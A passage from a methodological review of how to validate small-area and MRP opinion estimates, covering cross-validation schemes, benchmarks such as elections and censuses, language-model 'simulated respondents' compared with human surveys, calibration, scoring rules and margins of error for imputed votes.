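Kuh and colleagues fitted 15 models, one for each combination of the four characteristics. Each model's leave-one-out score was based on the probability it gave to each hidden answer. The correlation between these scores and the models' true quality was 0.98 (ignoring its sign) for predictions about individuals, but only 0.53 for the population share, or 0.69 when they weighted the sample to match the population.

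The score correctly ranked models with both important variables first and models with neither last. Models with only the bias variable estimated the population share almost as well as the full model, but the score ranked them slightly below models with only the precision variable. This is because hiding single respondents favors any characteristic that predicts the opinion, whether or not it also affects who responds. When Kuh and colleagues strengthened either variable's link with the opinion, the score ranked models with only that variable second, although models with only the bias variable gave the better population estimates in both cases. These mistakes matter because a real analyst may not have the full model among the candidates.

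The best model also depended on the area. Models without the precision variable could estimate the population share well, but they were much worse for groups defined by that variable. Leave-one-out scores averaged within each group barely distinguished good models from bad ones. They did better in a second simulation, which compared two ways of shrinking the estimates for twelve groups. The scores agreed best with the truth in the three smallest groups, with about 18 respondents each.

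### Adding up the errors before squaring them

Kennedy and colleagues trace the problem to how the score combines errors, which their two-person example illustrates. Their remedy works on whole demographic cells:

1. Remove all the respondents in one cell and fit the model to the rest.
2. Predict the share who agree in the removed cell.
3. Subtract the actual share among the removed respondents and keep the sign.
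4. Do this for every cell, average the differences with census weights and square only the result.

Here is an invented example for a town of 10,000 adults:

| Cell | Adults | Predicted | Observed | Difference | Effect on the town's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, centre | 3,000 | 60% | 70% (7 of 10) | −10 points | −3.0 points |
| Under 45, outskirts | 1,000 | 55% | 0% (0 of 1) | +55 points | +5.5 points |
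| 45 or over, centre | 4,000 | 45% | 40% (20 of 50) | +5 points | +2.0 points |
| 45 or over, outskirts | 2,000 | 40% | 45% (9 of 20) | −5 points | −1.0 points |

The estimated error is +3.5 points, or 12.25 after squaring. It depends heavily on the one young person from the outskirts. If that person had agreed, the cell's difference would have been −45 points and the estimated error −6.5.

To test the method, Kennedy and colleagues used the same four characteristics, a population of 20,000 and samples of 1,000 with at least one respondent in every cell. They compared a full model with one that lacked the precision variable, one that lacked the bias variable and one that lacked both. The new score ranked the models in their true order, with those that included the bias variable ahead of those that did not. Averaging the cells' squared errors in the usual way gave a very different order.

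The score was much worse at measuring the size of the error, which it considerably underestimated. Leaving out cells raised the score only slightly compared with testing the model on the data it was fitted to. Kennedy and colleagues have not found the cause and advise against treating the score as an estimate of the true error. So a pollster could use the score to choose between two models but not to tell readers how far off the published share might be. The full procedure is also slow. One simulated sample required 294 model fits, although a fast approximation gave nearly the same scores.

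For a single group, the analyst adds up only the cells in that group. This method again ranked the models correctly, clearly for groups defined by the two important variables and less clearly for other groups. As in the earlier study, the best model varied with the groups being estimated.

Real surveys leave many cells empty. When Kennedy and colleagues stopped guaranteeing a respondent in every cell, their samples covered only 29% of the cells on average. They used a trusted "reference model" to fill in the missing shares. This worked when the reference was the full model. When the reference lacked the bias variable, the ranking of models based on it differed from the ranking based on actual answers in the cells that had respondents. An analyst can compare these rankings on real data to detect a poor reference, but the comparison gives no direct evidence about the empty cells.

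### Splitting the survey within each area

Dong and Li compare estimates for whole areas and make the split inside each one. Their application is the share of Zambian women aged 15 to 49 who can read, from a 2024 survey that selected 545 small census areas, called clusters, and aimed for 25 households in each. Statistically, a share of women who can read is the same kind of quantity as a share of people who agree. The method has six steps:

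1. Randomly divide the households in every cluster into five parts, or folds. Each fold is then a smaller version of the whole survey.
2. Set one fold aside, fit the competing models to the other four and estimate every area's share.
3. Compute each area's direct estimate from the fold that was set aside, and square its difference from each model's estimate.
4. Repeat for all five folds and average the squared differences.
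5. Correct the average for the noise that the split introduces.
6. Compare the gap between two models' scores with a computed limit. If the gap is smaller, do not rank them.

For one area, let dₖ be the direct estimate from fold k and mₖ the model's estimate from the other four folds. Then

score = average of (mₖ − dₖ)² − v + 2c

where v is the variance of the five direct estimates and c is their covariance with the model's five estimates. Subtracting v removes the noise in the held-out answers, which is the same for every model. The covariance is usually negative. If one fold happens to contain many women who can read, the other four contain fewer, so a model fitted to those four gives a lower estimate. This widens the difference, especially for models that follow the area's data closely, and adding 2c takes the extra width out again.

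Suppose the five direct estimates for an area are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Model 1 reports the average of the other four folds each time, and Model 2 shrinks so strongly that it always reports 40%:

| | Average squared difference | v | 2c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 78.1 | 50 | −25 | 3.1 |
| Model 2 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Model 1's score is too good. An average of four such folds has a typical squared error of about 16, not 3. All five folds come from the same survey, and if that survey happened to find too many women who could read, every fold shares the excess. A model that reproduces the excess then looks accurate. A single survey cannot reveal how large this advantage is, but Dong and Li derive an approximate limit on how far it can distort the gap between two scores:

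limit = 2 × √(2 × D × (V₁ + V₂))

D is the variance of the area's direct estimate, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' estimates, all calculated from the full survey. In the example, D and V₁ are both 12.5. If V₂ is 1, the limit is about 37. The scores differ by 97, which is more than the limit, so Model 1 ranks higher. If Model 2 had always reported 45%, its score would have been 25 and the difference only 22, too small to rank the models. To compare the models across all areas, the analyst averages the scores and the limits with the same weights.

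Dong and Li tested the method on 50 simulated surveys of a population modelled on Zambia, where they knew the true literacy rates. Each survey had 50 clusters in each of the ten provinces and 30 households per cluster. They compared three models: one fitted to cluster-level counts of individual women's answers, a Fay–Herriot model, and a copy of the first with a setting that forced far too much shrinkage. In all 50 surveys, the method ranked the over-smoothed copy below the original by more than the limit. The difference between the original and the Fay–Herriot model never exceeded the limit, and the true errors of these two models were very similar. The conclusions were much the same for the country's 115 districts.

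This is good evidence that the method detects when a model shrinks estimates too much. It is weaker evidence that the method detects too little shrinkage, because none of the three models shrank too little and the score tends to make models that follow an area's own data look better than they are.

On the real survey, the method again rejected the over-smoothed model, this time in every province. The comparison between the other two models was inconclusive overall, but the Fay–Herriot model did better in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the provinces with the highest literacy, where the other model shrank the estimates more. Giving those provinces more weight could have changed the overall result. An organiser has to decide beforehand whether to weight every area equally or in proportion to its population.

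Analysts who have only published area estimates, without individual answers, can split each estimate into a training value and a test value. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026) study this method in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*. In its simplest form, the analyst draws random noise with the same variance as an area's direct estimate, then adds it to the estimate to get the training value and subtracts it to get the test value. If the sampling error follows a normal distribution with known variance, the errors in the two values are independent. But each value has twice the variance of the original estimate. Fitting a model to noisier data changes its error, by an amount that depends on how strongly the model shrinks the estimates. Putting more of the information into training reduces this problem but makes the test less stable, and Kawano, Parker and Li found no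 split that is best in every case.

Dong and Li's method assumes the direct estimates are right on average, as they are in a well-run random survey. On a deliberation platform where people choose whether to take part, the same split would show only how well a model recovers the views of the participants in each group.

### Leaving out a whole area

A common alternative is to hold out all the data from one area, predict its share from the other areas, and compare the prediction with the area's direct estimate. In Dong and Li's province-level simulation, the over-smoothed model scored better on this test in all 50 surveys.

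Shrinkage explains why. Suppose that 80% of women in a province can read, compared with 65% nationally. These are the estimates that two models might give:

| | With the province's data | Error | Without the province's data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted model | 78% | 2 points | 65% | 15 points |
| Over-smoothed model | 67% | 13 points | 65% | 15 points |

The well-fitted model is much better in normal use because it uses data from the province's own respondents. Without that data, its estimate is based on little more than the national average, which is close to what the over-smoothed model estimates anyway. The test therefore hides the main difference between the models, and minor differences determine which one scores better. A flexible model's predictions for an unseen area also tend to vary more from sample to sample, which worsens its score.

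The ranking does not always reverse. On the real Zambian survey, the well-fitted model had a slightly lower error score than the over-smoothed one when provinces were left out (0.0233 against 0.0240). When districts were left out, the over-smoothed model had the lower error (0.0179 against 0.0256).

Hiding whole areas is the right test when the model must estimate areas with no respondents. In Dong and Li's simulated surveys, between 16 and 26 of the 115 districts had none. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026), which applies MRP to data on how far people travel, hid a fifth of the municipalities at a time because its model had to work in new places. Its predictions for single demographic cells in the hidden municipalities were typically off by a factor of about two.

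### Treating a very large survey as the truth

Researchers can avoid much of the noise if tens of thousands of people have been asked the same question. They treat each state's share in that large survey as the truth, draw a sample from it the size of an ordinary poll, apply MRP to the sample and compare the estimates with the full survey's shares. If no single survey is large enough, they pool several that used the same wording. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) still uses this design, with 500 repetitions and samples of 2,000, to test estimates of how policy opinions and party identification combine in each state.

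*How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?* (Lax and Phillips, 2009) compared MRP with direct estimates for US states, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data on the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well with very large samples. As samples shrank, the direct estimates quickly got worse, while the MRP estimates barely did. Lax and Phillips concluded that a national sample of about 1,400 people could produce respectable state estimates, which would let researchers study state opinion on many more issues.

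Buttice and Highton doubted that results for so few questions would hold in general. They found 89 policy questions, each asked of at least 25,000 people in large US election surveys. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, applied MRP with the usual predictors to each, and calculated the correlation between the estimated and true shares across states. The average correlation for a question ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.50 for 33 of the 89 questions.

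A correlation would be perfect even if every state's estimate were 10 points too high, so Buttice and Highton also measured the size of the errors. For nearly half the questions, the average error was more than three-quarters of the standard deviation of true opinion across states. Errors that large can easily put states in the wrong order.

Thirteen questions on abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research did much better, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the rest. Lax and Phillips had tested MRP on one of its most favourable subjects. On these issues states differ more from one another, and the usual state-level predictors, the presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, explain more of the differences. Buttice and Highton confirmed that both conditions matter by simulating 100,000 people and drawing 500 samples of 1,500 for each combination. These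 are the average correlations:

| | Opinion differs little between states | Opinion differs a lot between states |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state-level predictors | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strong state-level predictors | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The combination with the highest correlation produced 90% intervals that contained the true share only 79% of the time. At least one other combination had more trustworthy margins of error.

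An analyst with one real sample of 1,500 cannot reliably tell which box of this table applies, because measuring either condition requires the true state shares. Buttice and Highton therefore ask researchers to explain why their predictors should be closely related to the opinion being estimated. They do not recommend returning to direct estimates, which tended to be even worse where MRP did badly. Raising the sample size to 10,000 increased the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75, but raising it to 3,000 hardly helped.

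Even a very large survey can have few respondents in small states. Buttice and Highton mention a question with 30,000 respondents, only 95 of them in Vermont, so the "true" share there has a typical error of about 5 points. The design also favors MRP, because the population counts for each cell came from the large survey itself and so exactly matched the population being estimated. The small samples are drawn from the large survey and share any bias it has, including bias from people who refused to take part, so the comparison cannot detect that bias.

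## Comparison with elections, censuses and independent surveys

An outside benchmark is a figure for the same population from a separate source, such as an election result, a census or an independent survey. It can reveal that a survey missed certain kinds of people, which splitting or resampling the survey cannot do because those people are missing from every part. Comparing an imputed share with a benchmark tests everything that led to the share: who took part, which questions they answered, how the model filled the gaps and how the analyst weighted the results. Predicting hidden votes tests only the model, and only on people who voted.

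Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show how much a test on held-out answers can differ from a comparison with official counts. In spring 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from US adults, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*, compared both with official counts of people who had received a first dose. In May, Delphi–Facebook was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse was 14 points too high, although the textbook margin of error for 250,000 responses is ±0.2 points. An Axios–Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates. Hiding some of the Facebook answers and predicting them from the rest would not have exposed the error, because both parts contained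 too many vaccinated people.

### The limits of a benchmark

Benchmarks also contain errors. Official vaccination counts were revised as late reports came in, so Bradley and colleagues also calculated that the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 points if the counts were off by 5%. When the benchmark is another survey, the evaluator has to subtract that survey's sampling variance from the average squared difference, as in the earlier comparison with new respondents.

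An evaluator also has to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate. Suppose an imputed share is 52% and an independent poll of 1,000 people finds 51%. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because small polls rarely detect even large errors. Hou and Wang recommend an equivalence test, which an estimate passes only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the preset tolerance. If the poll is the only source of uncertainty, the interval here runs from −1.6 to +3.6 points, so the imputation passes with a tolerance of 5 points but fails with one of 3.

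Benchmarks rarely cover the question whose answers the analyst imputed. Elections count votes for parties and censuses record facts such as age and schooling, but neither records, for example, what people think of identity checks on social media. Even a referendum on the same subject may use different wording, come after a long campaign and include only people who voted.

Most benchmarks are also coarser than the estimates. Dong and Li note that researchers widely regard census data as the gold standard for checking small-area estimates, but census data seldom exist for such small areas.

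### District opinion and referendum results

Some US states have published referendum results in enough detail to check opinion estimates for individual districts. *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?* (Warshaw and Rodden, 2010 working paper; journal article 2012) used these results to test MRP. The estimates came from a 2004 survey in which about 17,000 people said whether they opposed state laws permitting same-sex marriage, with about 39 respondents per congressional district and nine per state senate district. The model combined each person's sex, race and education with facts about the district and state, such as average income and the share of evangelicals and Mormons.

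They then compared the estimates with district votes on constitutional bans on same-sex marriage in Arizona, California, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin:

| Average error, ignoring its direction | Direct estimates | MRP |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional districts | 6.8 points | 5.6 points |
| State senate districts | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

In the state senate districts, the correlation with the referendum results was 0.53 for direct estimates and 0.73 for MRP. Warshaw and Rodden also studied the minimum wage and stem-cell research, using a sample of 30,000 and votes from two states for each issue. MRP's errors were about a quarter smaller than those of direct estimates.

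The 6.6 points reflect differences between the survey and the ballot measures as well as MRP's error. The survey asked about ordinary laws, while the ballots proposed constitutional amendments. Warshaw and Rodden counted undecided respondents as not opposed, and California's vote on its ban came four years after the survey. These differences affect both MRP and direct estimates, so the evidence that MRP is more accurate than direct estimates is stronger than the evidence of how accurate it is.

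MRP's advantage also depends on the purpose. Caughey and Warshaw (2019) distance themselves from describing MRP as the "gold standard" for estimating opinion in small areas. They argue that direct estimates can be preferable when avoiding bias matters more than reducing noise, especially in studies of why opinion differs between places.

### British election forecasts

British pollsters use MRP to forecast the vote in every parliamentary constituency. They publish the forecasts before the election, so they cannot adjust the model to fit the result. These are the final forecasts of the polling company YouGov for three general elections, with vote shares for Great Britain:

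| | Vote forecast | Vote result | Seats forecast | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Conservative | 42% | 43% | 302 | 317 |
| 2017, Labour | 38% | 41% | 269 | 262 |
| 2019, Conservative | 43% | 45% | 339 | 365 |
| 2019, Labour | 34% | 33% | 231 | 202 |
| 2024, Conservative | 22% | 24% | 102 | 121 |
| 2024, Labour | 39% | 35% | 431 | 411 |

The 2017 forecast made MRP famous in Britain because YouGov used it to predict a parliament without a majority when most other polls suggested a Conservative win. YouGov correctly predicted the winner in 93% of constituencies, but assuming that every constituency would keep the party it already had would have been right in about nine in ten.

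A more accurate forecast of votes did not always mean a more accurate forecast of seats. In 2019, the forecast Conservative and Labour vote shares were within 2 points of the result, but the forecast Conservative majority was 28 and the actual majority was 80. In 2024, the forecast for Labour's vote share was 4 points too high, but the forecast for its seats was closer to the result than the 2019 seat forecast had been. Judging the 2024 model by its seat forecast would therefore have overstated how accurately it measured public support for Labour.

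Other firms' forecasts of Conservative seats in 2024 varied widely. In the last days of the campaign, More in Common forecast 126, YouGov 102 and Survation 64. Savanta had forecast 53 about two weeks earlier. The Conservatives won 121. All these firms used MRP, but with different samples, predictors and ways of handling undecided voters, so one firm's success is weak evidence that another firm's model is accurate. All four also overestimated Labour's seats, with forecasts from 430 to 516, so averaging them would not have removed the error.

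The hundreds of constituency results in an election are not independent tests. If a pollster's sample contains too many Labour supporters nationally, the forecasts for most constituencies will be wrong in the same direction. The three elections in the table are therefore closer to three tests than to two thousand. In all three, YouGov underestimated both the Conservative vote and the number of Conservative seats.

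### A correct total above wrong regional estimates

Most benchmarks give only a national figure, and regional errors can cancel out in it. Some analysts also adjust their estimates until they add up to the known total, which makes agreement with that total meaningless as a test. Suppose a country holds a referendum and publishes only the national result, 54% in favour. A model that shrinks regional estimates too strongly had put support at 58%, so the analyst subtracts 4 points everywhere:

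| | Share of voters | True support | Model | Model after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 40% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Suburbs | 40% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Villages | 20% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| Whole country | 100% | 54% | 58% | 54% |

The adjusted total is exactly right, but the estimate for cities is worse than before, and the one for villages is still 20 points too high, showing an even split on a proposal that 70% of village voters rejected. Dong and Li therefore accept comparisons with a total as a way to reject a bad method, but not as evidence that its estimates for smaller areas are right. They warn that models that shrink estimates too much are especially likely to match the national result while getting smaller areas wrong.

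A census of the areas themselves avoids this problem. Fay and Herriot included such a check in the 1979 paper that introduced their model. They estimated income per person in small US places from the sample of households that had answered the income questions in the 1970 census. In 1973, the Census Bureau carried out complete counts in a random selection of these places. For places with fewer than 500 people, the model's estimates differed from the counted figure by 22% on average, compared with 29% for direct estimates and 32% when the county's average was used for every place. The model's average error is still large for anyone who needs the figure for one particular village.

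### Simulated respondents and human surveys

Researchers usually judge simulated respondents by comparing their answers with those in a human survey. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes a large test by the Pew Research Center, which concluded that simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly. Pew had language models answer three recent questionnaires from its American Trends Panel as "digital twins" of human respondents. According to Hou and Wang, the simulated shares were off by about 12 percentage points on average over nearly 300 questions. This average ignores the direction of the errors, so it cannot show whether the simulations leaned one way.

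An average error of 12 points is what would be expected from a poll of about eleven randomly chosen people on an evenly split yes-or-no question. That sample size is within the range of 6 to 23 people that Bang and colleagues found for sixteen models on older surveys. A survey of several thousand people has a sampling error of only a point or two, so noise in the human answers cannot explain much of the 12 points. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that the simulated respondents gave some answers almost unanimously and tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

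Other comparisons look more favourable, partly because they use different measures. On the US General Social Survey, *When Synthetic Users Fail* treats divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 as essentially matching the human distribution. But on an evenly split yes-or-no question, divergences of that size correspond to errors of roughly 12 to 18 percentage points in the share who say yes, so a score close to zero can hide an error large enough to reverse a majority.

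The same paper tested its four models on sixteen questions about values from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Divergences were 0.23 to 0.38 when the models gave single answers, but fell to about 0.04 for the three larger models when they gave probabilities, although one of those three often failed to return a usable answer. None of the four predicted more than 28% of individual answers correctly. Simply predicting the most common answer among separate respondents with similar demographics was correct 39% of the time.

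D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on attitudes to artificial intelligence. Some of the four language models they tested reproduced much of the ordering of age and education groups, and some of the differences between countries, even when they got the level of support wrong. Such a model might help a researcher decide which groups to study, but not estimate what percentage of each group agrees. The models received the profiles of people who had answered the survey, so the test did not check whether a simulated population would contain the right mix of people. If the survey had missed a certain kind of person, the simulation would have missed them too, and comparing the two would not have revealed the gap.

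Hou and Wang reviewed 27 reports that compared language models with human data and counted what each had tested. A report can appear in several rows:

| What the report compared with human data | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | 6 |
| Distributions of answers, such as support shares | 23 |
| Connections between answers | 5 |
| Differences between groups | 19 |
| Corrected estimates and effects in experiments | 7 |
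| Whether intervals contain the true value | 2 |

Support shares are tested most often, closely followed by differences between groups. There is little evidence about margins of error, and neither of the two reports provides any for small groups.

### When the model has read the results

A human survey is a poor benchmark for a language model that was trained on the survey's results, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorized the published results for 60 of 100 test questions, and its average error is 1 point on those and 10 points on the other 40. Its overall average error is 4.6 points, but its expected error on a new question with unpublished results is about 10 points.

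*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on congressional voting intention. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. One possible reason is that the model had memorized published results for the two familiar questions. Another is that answers to those questions depend heavily on party loyalty, which makes them easier to predict for any model that knows a person's party.

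Someone who wants to estimate this year's approval rating can legitimately use last year's survey result. A problem arises when an evaluator presents an answer the model recalled as evidence that it can infer unknown ones. Researchers can cause a similar problem by trying many prompts and keeping the one that best matches the published survey.

Hou and Wang recommend testing models on questions that people have not yet answered. The evaluator saves the predictions, along with the model version and prompt, and collects the human answers afterwards. The model must not be able to search the web for results in the meantime. Morris and Leff came close to this design in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. They invited other researchers to submit questions and put these to 2,000 US adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulated sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on political and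 non-political subjects alike.

Elections held after a model's training offer the same protection. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with averages of real polls from the same day in 14 US Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the averages. The error in either candidate's share of the two-party vote is half the error in the margin, or about 4 and 3 points. With only 14 races, a single race that the simulation missed by 20 points and the polling average got exactly right would account for the whole difference.

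Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in these results and in those of the other two studies by Morris and colleagues. Contamination does not make every model look more accurate than it is. The models that Bang and colleagues tested did at least as well on polls too recent to be in their training data as on older ones, although the newer polls came mostly from countries where the models are more accurate.

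### Questions that have no benchmark

A successful comparison is most informative about questions closely tied to the benchmark. In the vaccination surveys, every respondent was vaccinated, willing to be vaccinated or hesitant. If a survey overstates the vaccinated share by 17 points, it must understate the other two shares by 17 points in total. An analyst who knew the official count could therefore work out the combined error in those two shares, but not how it was divided between them.

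Most political opinions are less closely related to anything governments count. Warshaw and Rodden found that a congressional district's presidential vote generally had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with its opinion on each of six issues. The vote therefore accounts for about 36% to 49% of the variation in opinion between districts (the square of the correlation). A model could reproduce the presidential vote exactly in every district and still miss more than half of the variation in opinion on, say, the minimum wage. Agreement with the last election is also no evidence that the sample was sound if the pollster weighted the sample to match that election.

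The bias from missing people also changes from one question to the next because, in Meng's formula, it depends on the correlation between responding and the particular opinion. A consultation might attract the right mix of left-wing and right-wing voters but far too many people who distrust social-media companies. Its estimates would then match an election result but be badly wrong about support for fining those companies.

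Checking several benchmarks gives a better idea of what error to expect. Suppose an organiser compares imputed shares with reliable outside figures for 19 questions, and the largest error is 8 points. If the new question were effectively a random draw from the same pool, its error would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all 19 earlier errors, so the organiser could reasonably expect an error of no more than 8 points.

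Questions with benchmarks are rarely a random selection. They mostly concern votes, behaviour and personal circumstances, while the propositions in a consultation concern new policies that participants may never have considered. To make the 19 questions more comparable, the organiser could choose them at random from the consultation's own propositions and pay for an independent random-sample survey on each. It would be safer to also include in the survey any proposition important enough to decide a policy.

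## Calibration and margins of error

Many imputation models give a probability for each predicted vote, and many reports give a margin of error for each support share. Evaluators can test both if they have enough true answers. If a model gives Ana a 70% chance of agreeing with identity checks, evaluators cannot tell from her vote alone whether the 70% was right. But if the model gives 200 people a 70% chance, about 140 of them should agree. A model is calibrated if, at every probability level, the predicted probability matches the share of people who actually agree.

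### Drawing a reliability table

To draw a reliability table, an evaluator sorts held-out votes into bins by their predicted probability of "agree". The evaluator then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share who really agreed. Here is an invented table for 1,000 votes:

| Predicted chance of "agree" | Votes | Average prediction | Actually agreed | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
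| 0–25% | 200 | 15% | 24% | +9 points |
| 25–50% | 300 | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| 50–75% | 300 | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| 75–100% | 200 | 85% | 76% | −9 points |

This model is overconfident, meaning its low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high. These errors cancel over the whole table, where the average prediction and the actual share are both 50%. But for a popular proposition whose voters nearly all fall in the top bin, the model would predict 85% support when the true figure is 76%.

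Small bins produce gaps by chance. With 200 votes in a bin, the observed share has a typical error of about 3 points, so the 9-point gaps are probably real and the 3-point gaps may not be. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates miscalibration with 20 multiple-choice questions on which the leading option received 80% of the responses but was correct only 75% of the time. That gap is one question, and the typical error for 20 questions is 9 points, so the same result from 20 real questions would not be evidence of miscalibration.

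The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of votes in each bin. Here it is 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.4 points. The result depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 votes were in one bin, the error would be zero because the positive and negative gaps would cancel.

A calibrated model can also be useless for telling people apart. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a model is calibrated if it always predicts the overall average. In the example, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated.

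### Scoring the probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual vote into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Two common rules have this property, and lower is better for both:

- The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of "agree" and the vote, counted as 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree".
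- The log score, in the version used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the vote that was actually cast.

If someone's true chance of agreeing is 60% and a model predicts a probability of v, the expected Brier score is 0.6 × (1 − v)² + 0.4 × v², which simplifies to (v − 0.6)² + 0.24. The 0.24 comes from the person's unpredictability, so a better prediction can reduce only the first term, which is zero when v is 0.6. Hou and Wang derive the same result for questions with any number of options.

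| Stated chance of "agree" | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 60% (true) | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.330 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |

Accuracy is the same in every row because it depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls, so it does not reward a model for predicting 60% rather than 99%. The log score penalizes extreme confidence much more than the Brier score does, and one wrong prediction at 100% makes a model's log score infinitely bad.

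Proper scores combine calibration with the ability to distinguish people who agree from people who don't. If all predictions within a bin equal the bin's average, the overconfident model in the reliability table has a Brier score of 0.224. The calibrated model that gives everyone 50% scores 0.250, which is worse. Replacing each of the overconfident model's bin predictions with the share who actually agreed would remove a 9-point error for people in the top bin but improve the model's score only to 0.220. An evaluator who wants accurate support shares therefore needs the reliability table as well as the score.

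### Calibrated overall, wrong for each group

Suppose a model gives 100 city dwellers and 100 villagers the same 70% chance of agreeing:

| | Predicted | Actually agreed | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 70% | 85 of 100 | +15 points |
| Village | 70% | 55 of 100 | −15 points |
| Everyone | 70% | 140 of 200 | 0 |

The combined row looks perfect, but the model's predictions hide a 30-point disagreement. A separate reliability table for each group shows this but needs many more votes. Checking one bin to within 5 points takes about 320 votes if the true share is 70%, so four bins need about 1,300 votes, and four bins for each of six groups need about 7,700.

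Groups also overlap. A model could be calibrated for villagers and for people under 45 but not for villagers under 45. Multicalibration, introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group on a chosen list, including overlapping ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* works out how much data this takes. The number of answers needed for a tolerated error ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For multicalibration, it grows roughly as 1/ε³ in the worst case if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Reducing the error from 10 points to 1 therefore takes about 100 times as much data for ordinary calibration and 1,000 times for multicalibration.

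With a fixed list of groups, the required sample size still grows as 1/ε², because a model can predict the average for each combination of groups. However, five yes-or-no characteristics create up to 32 combinations, and ten create up to 1,024. These results also assume that the answers come from a random sample of the population of interest, but votes on a deliberation platform do not come from one.

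A low multicalibration error can hide a serious failure in a small group, because the usual definition weights each group's error by its share of the population. If a group makes up 2% of participants and the model is wrong about it by 50 points, the group's weighted error is only 1 point. An organiser who cares about small minorities should also look at each group's unweighted error.

### Imputed votes are not extra respondents

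Goldberg and colleagues cite early work in which a language model's vote predictions were well calibrated, but they still list as an unsolved problem how to calculate margins of error for results that include inferred votes. The simplest mistake in calculating them is to count each inferred vote as a real one.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen residents join a consultation and 300 of them vote on a proposition, with 60% agreeing. The other 700 didn't vote, for reasons unrelated to their opinions, and the model has no other data on them, so it imputes 60% support among them. An analyst who treats all 1,000 votes as real reports a margin of 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1,000), or ±3.0 points. But only 300 people voted, so the correct margin is ±5.5 points. The analyst's "95%" interval would contain the true share only about 72% of the time.

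Multiple imputation, described earlier, corrects this. The statistician Donald Rubin gave the standard rules for combining the results. With m completed datasets,

total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets

The variance within a dataset is the usual sampling variance, calculated as if every vote were real. The variance between datasets measures how much the estimated share changes when the imputed votes change. Suppose five completed datasets give support of 57%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 63%. The variance between them is 5 squared points, and the variance within each is about 2.4. The total is 2.4 + 1.2 × 5 = 8.4, which gives a margin of about ±5.7 points with the usual multiplier of 1.96. With only five datasets, the multiplier should be about 2.3, which widens the margin to ±6.7 points. Using more datasets brings the multiplier closer to 1.96.

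The imputed votes must also reflect uncertainty about the model itself. If the analyst draws all 700 votes with a fixed 60% chance of "agree" each time, the datasets vary too little, because the 60% is itself an estimate from 300 people. The analyst should first draw a new plausible value for that percentage, then draw the votes. With a large number of datasets, the margins are:

| Treatment of the 700 missing votes | Margin of error |
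|---|---|
| Counted as real votes | ±3.0 points |
| Redrawn with a fixed 60% chance | ±4.0 points |
| Redrawn with a new plausible chance each time | ±5.5 points |

The last margin is the same as for the 300 real votes alone, as it should be when the model has no other information. A model that used people's past votes well could reduce it to between 3.0 and 5.5 points. If the report concerned only the 1,000 participants, counting imputed votes as real would give a margin of zero, but the correct margin would be ±4.6 points.

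MRP handles the same problem with posterior draws, which are thousands of plausible sets of parameter values that a Bayesian model produces instead of one best set. The analyst calculates the population share from each draw. In the earlier example of a town with 4,000 younger and 6,000 older adults, one draw might put support at 65% among the younger and 41% among the older, which gives 50.6% overall. Another might put it at 60% and 43%, which gives 49.8%. The range covered by the middle 95% of these results is the 95% interval for the town.

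### Why more simulated answers can make an interval worse

Rubin's rules and posterior draws account for chance and for uncertainty within the model. They do not account for a model that is consistently wrong, like the one in Hou and Wang's earlier example, which generates "agree" 50% of the time when 45% of people agree. The exact calculation uses Wilson intervals, a standard type of confidence interval for percentages:

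| Simulated answers | Expected number of "agree" answers | Numbers for which the interval contains 45% | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
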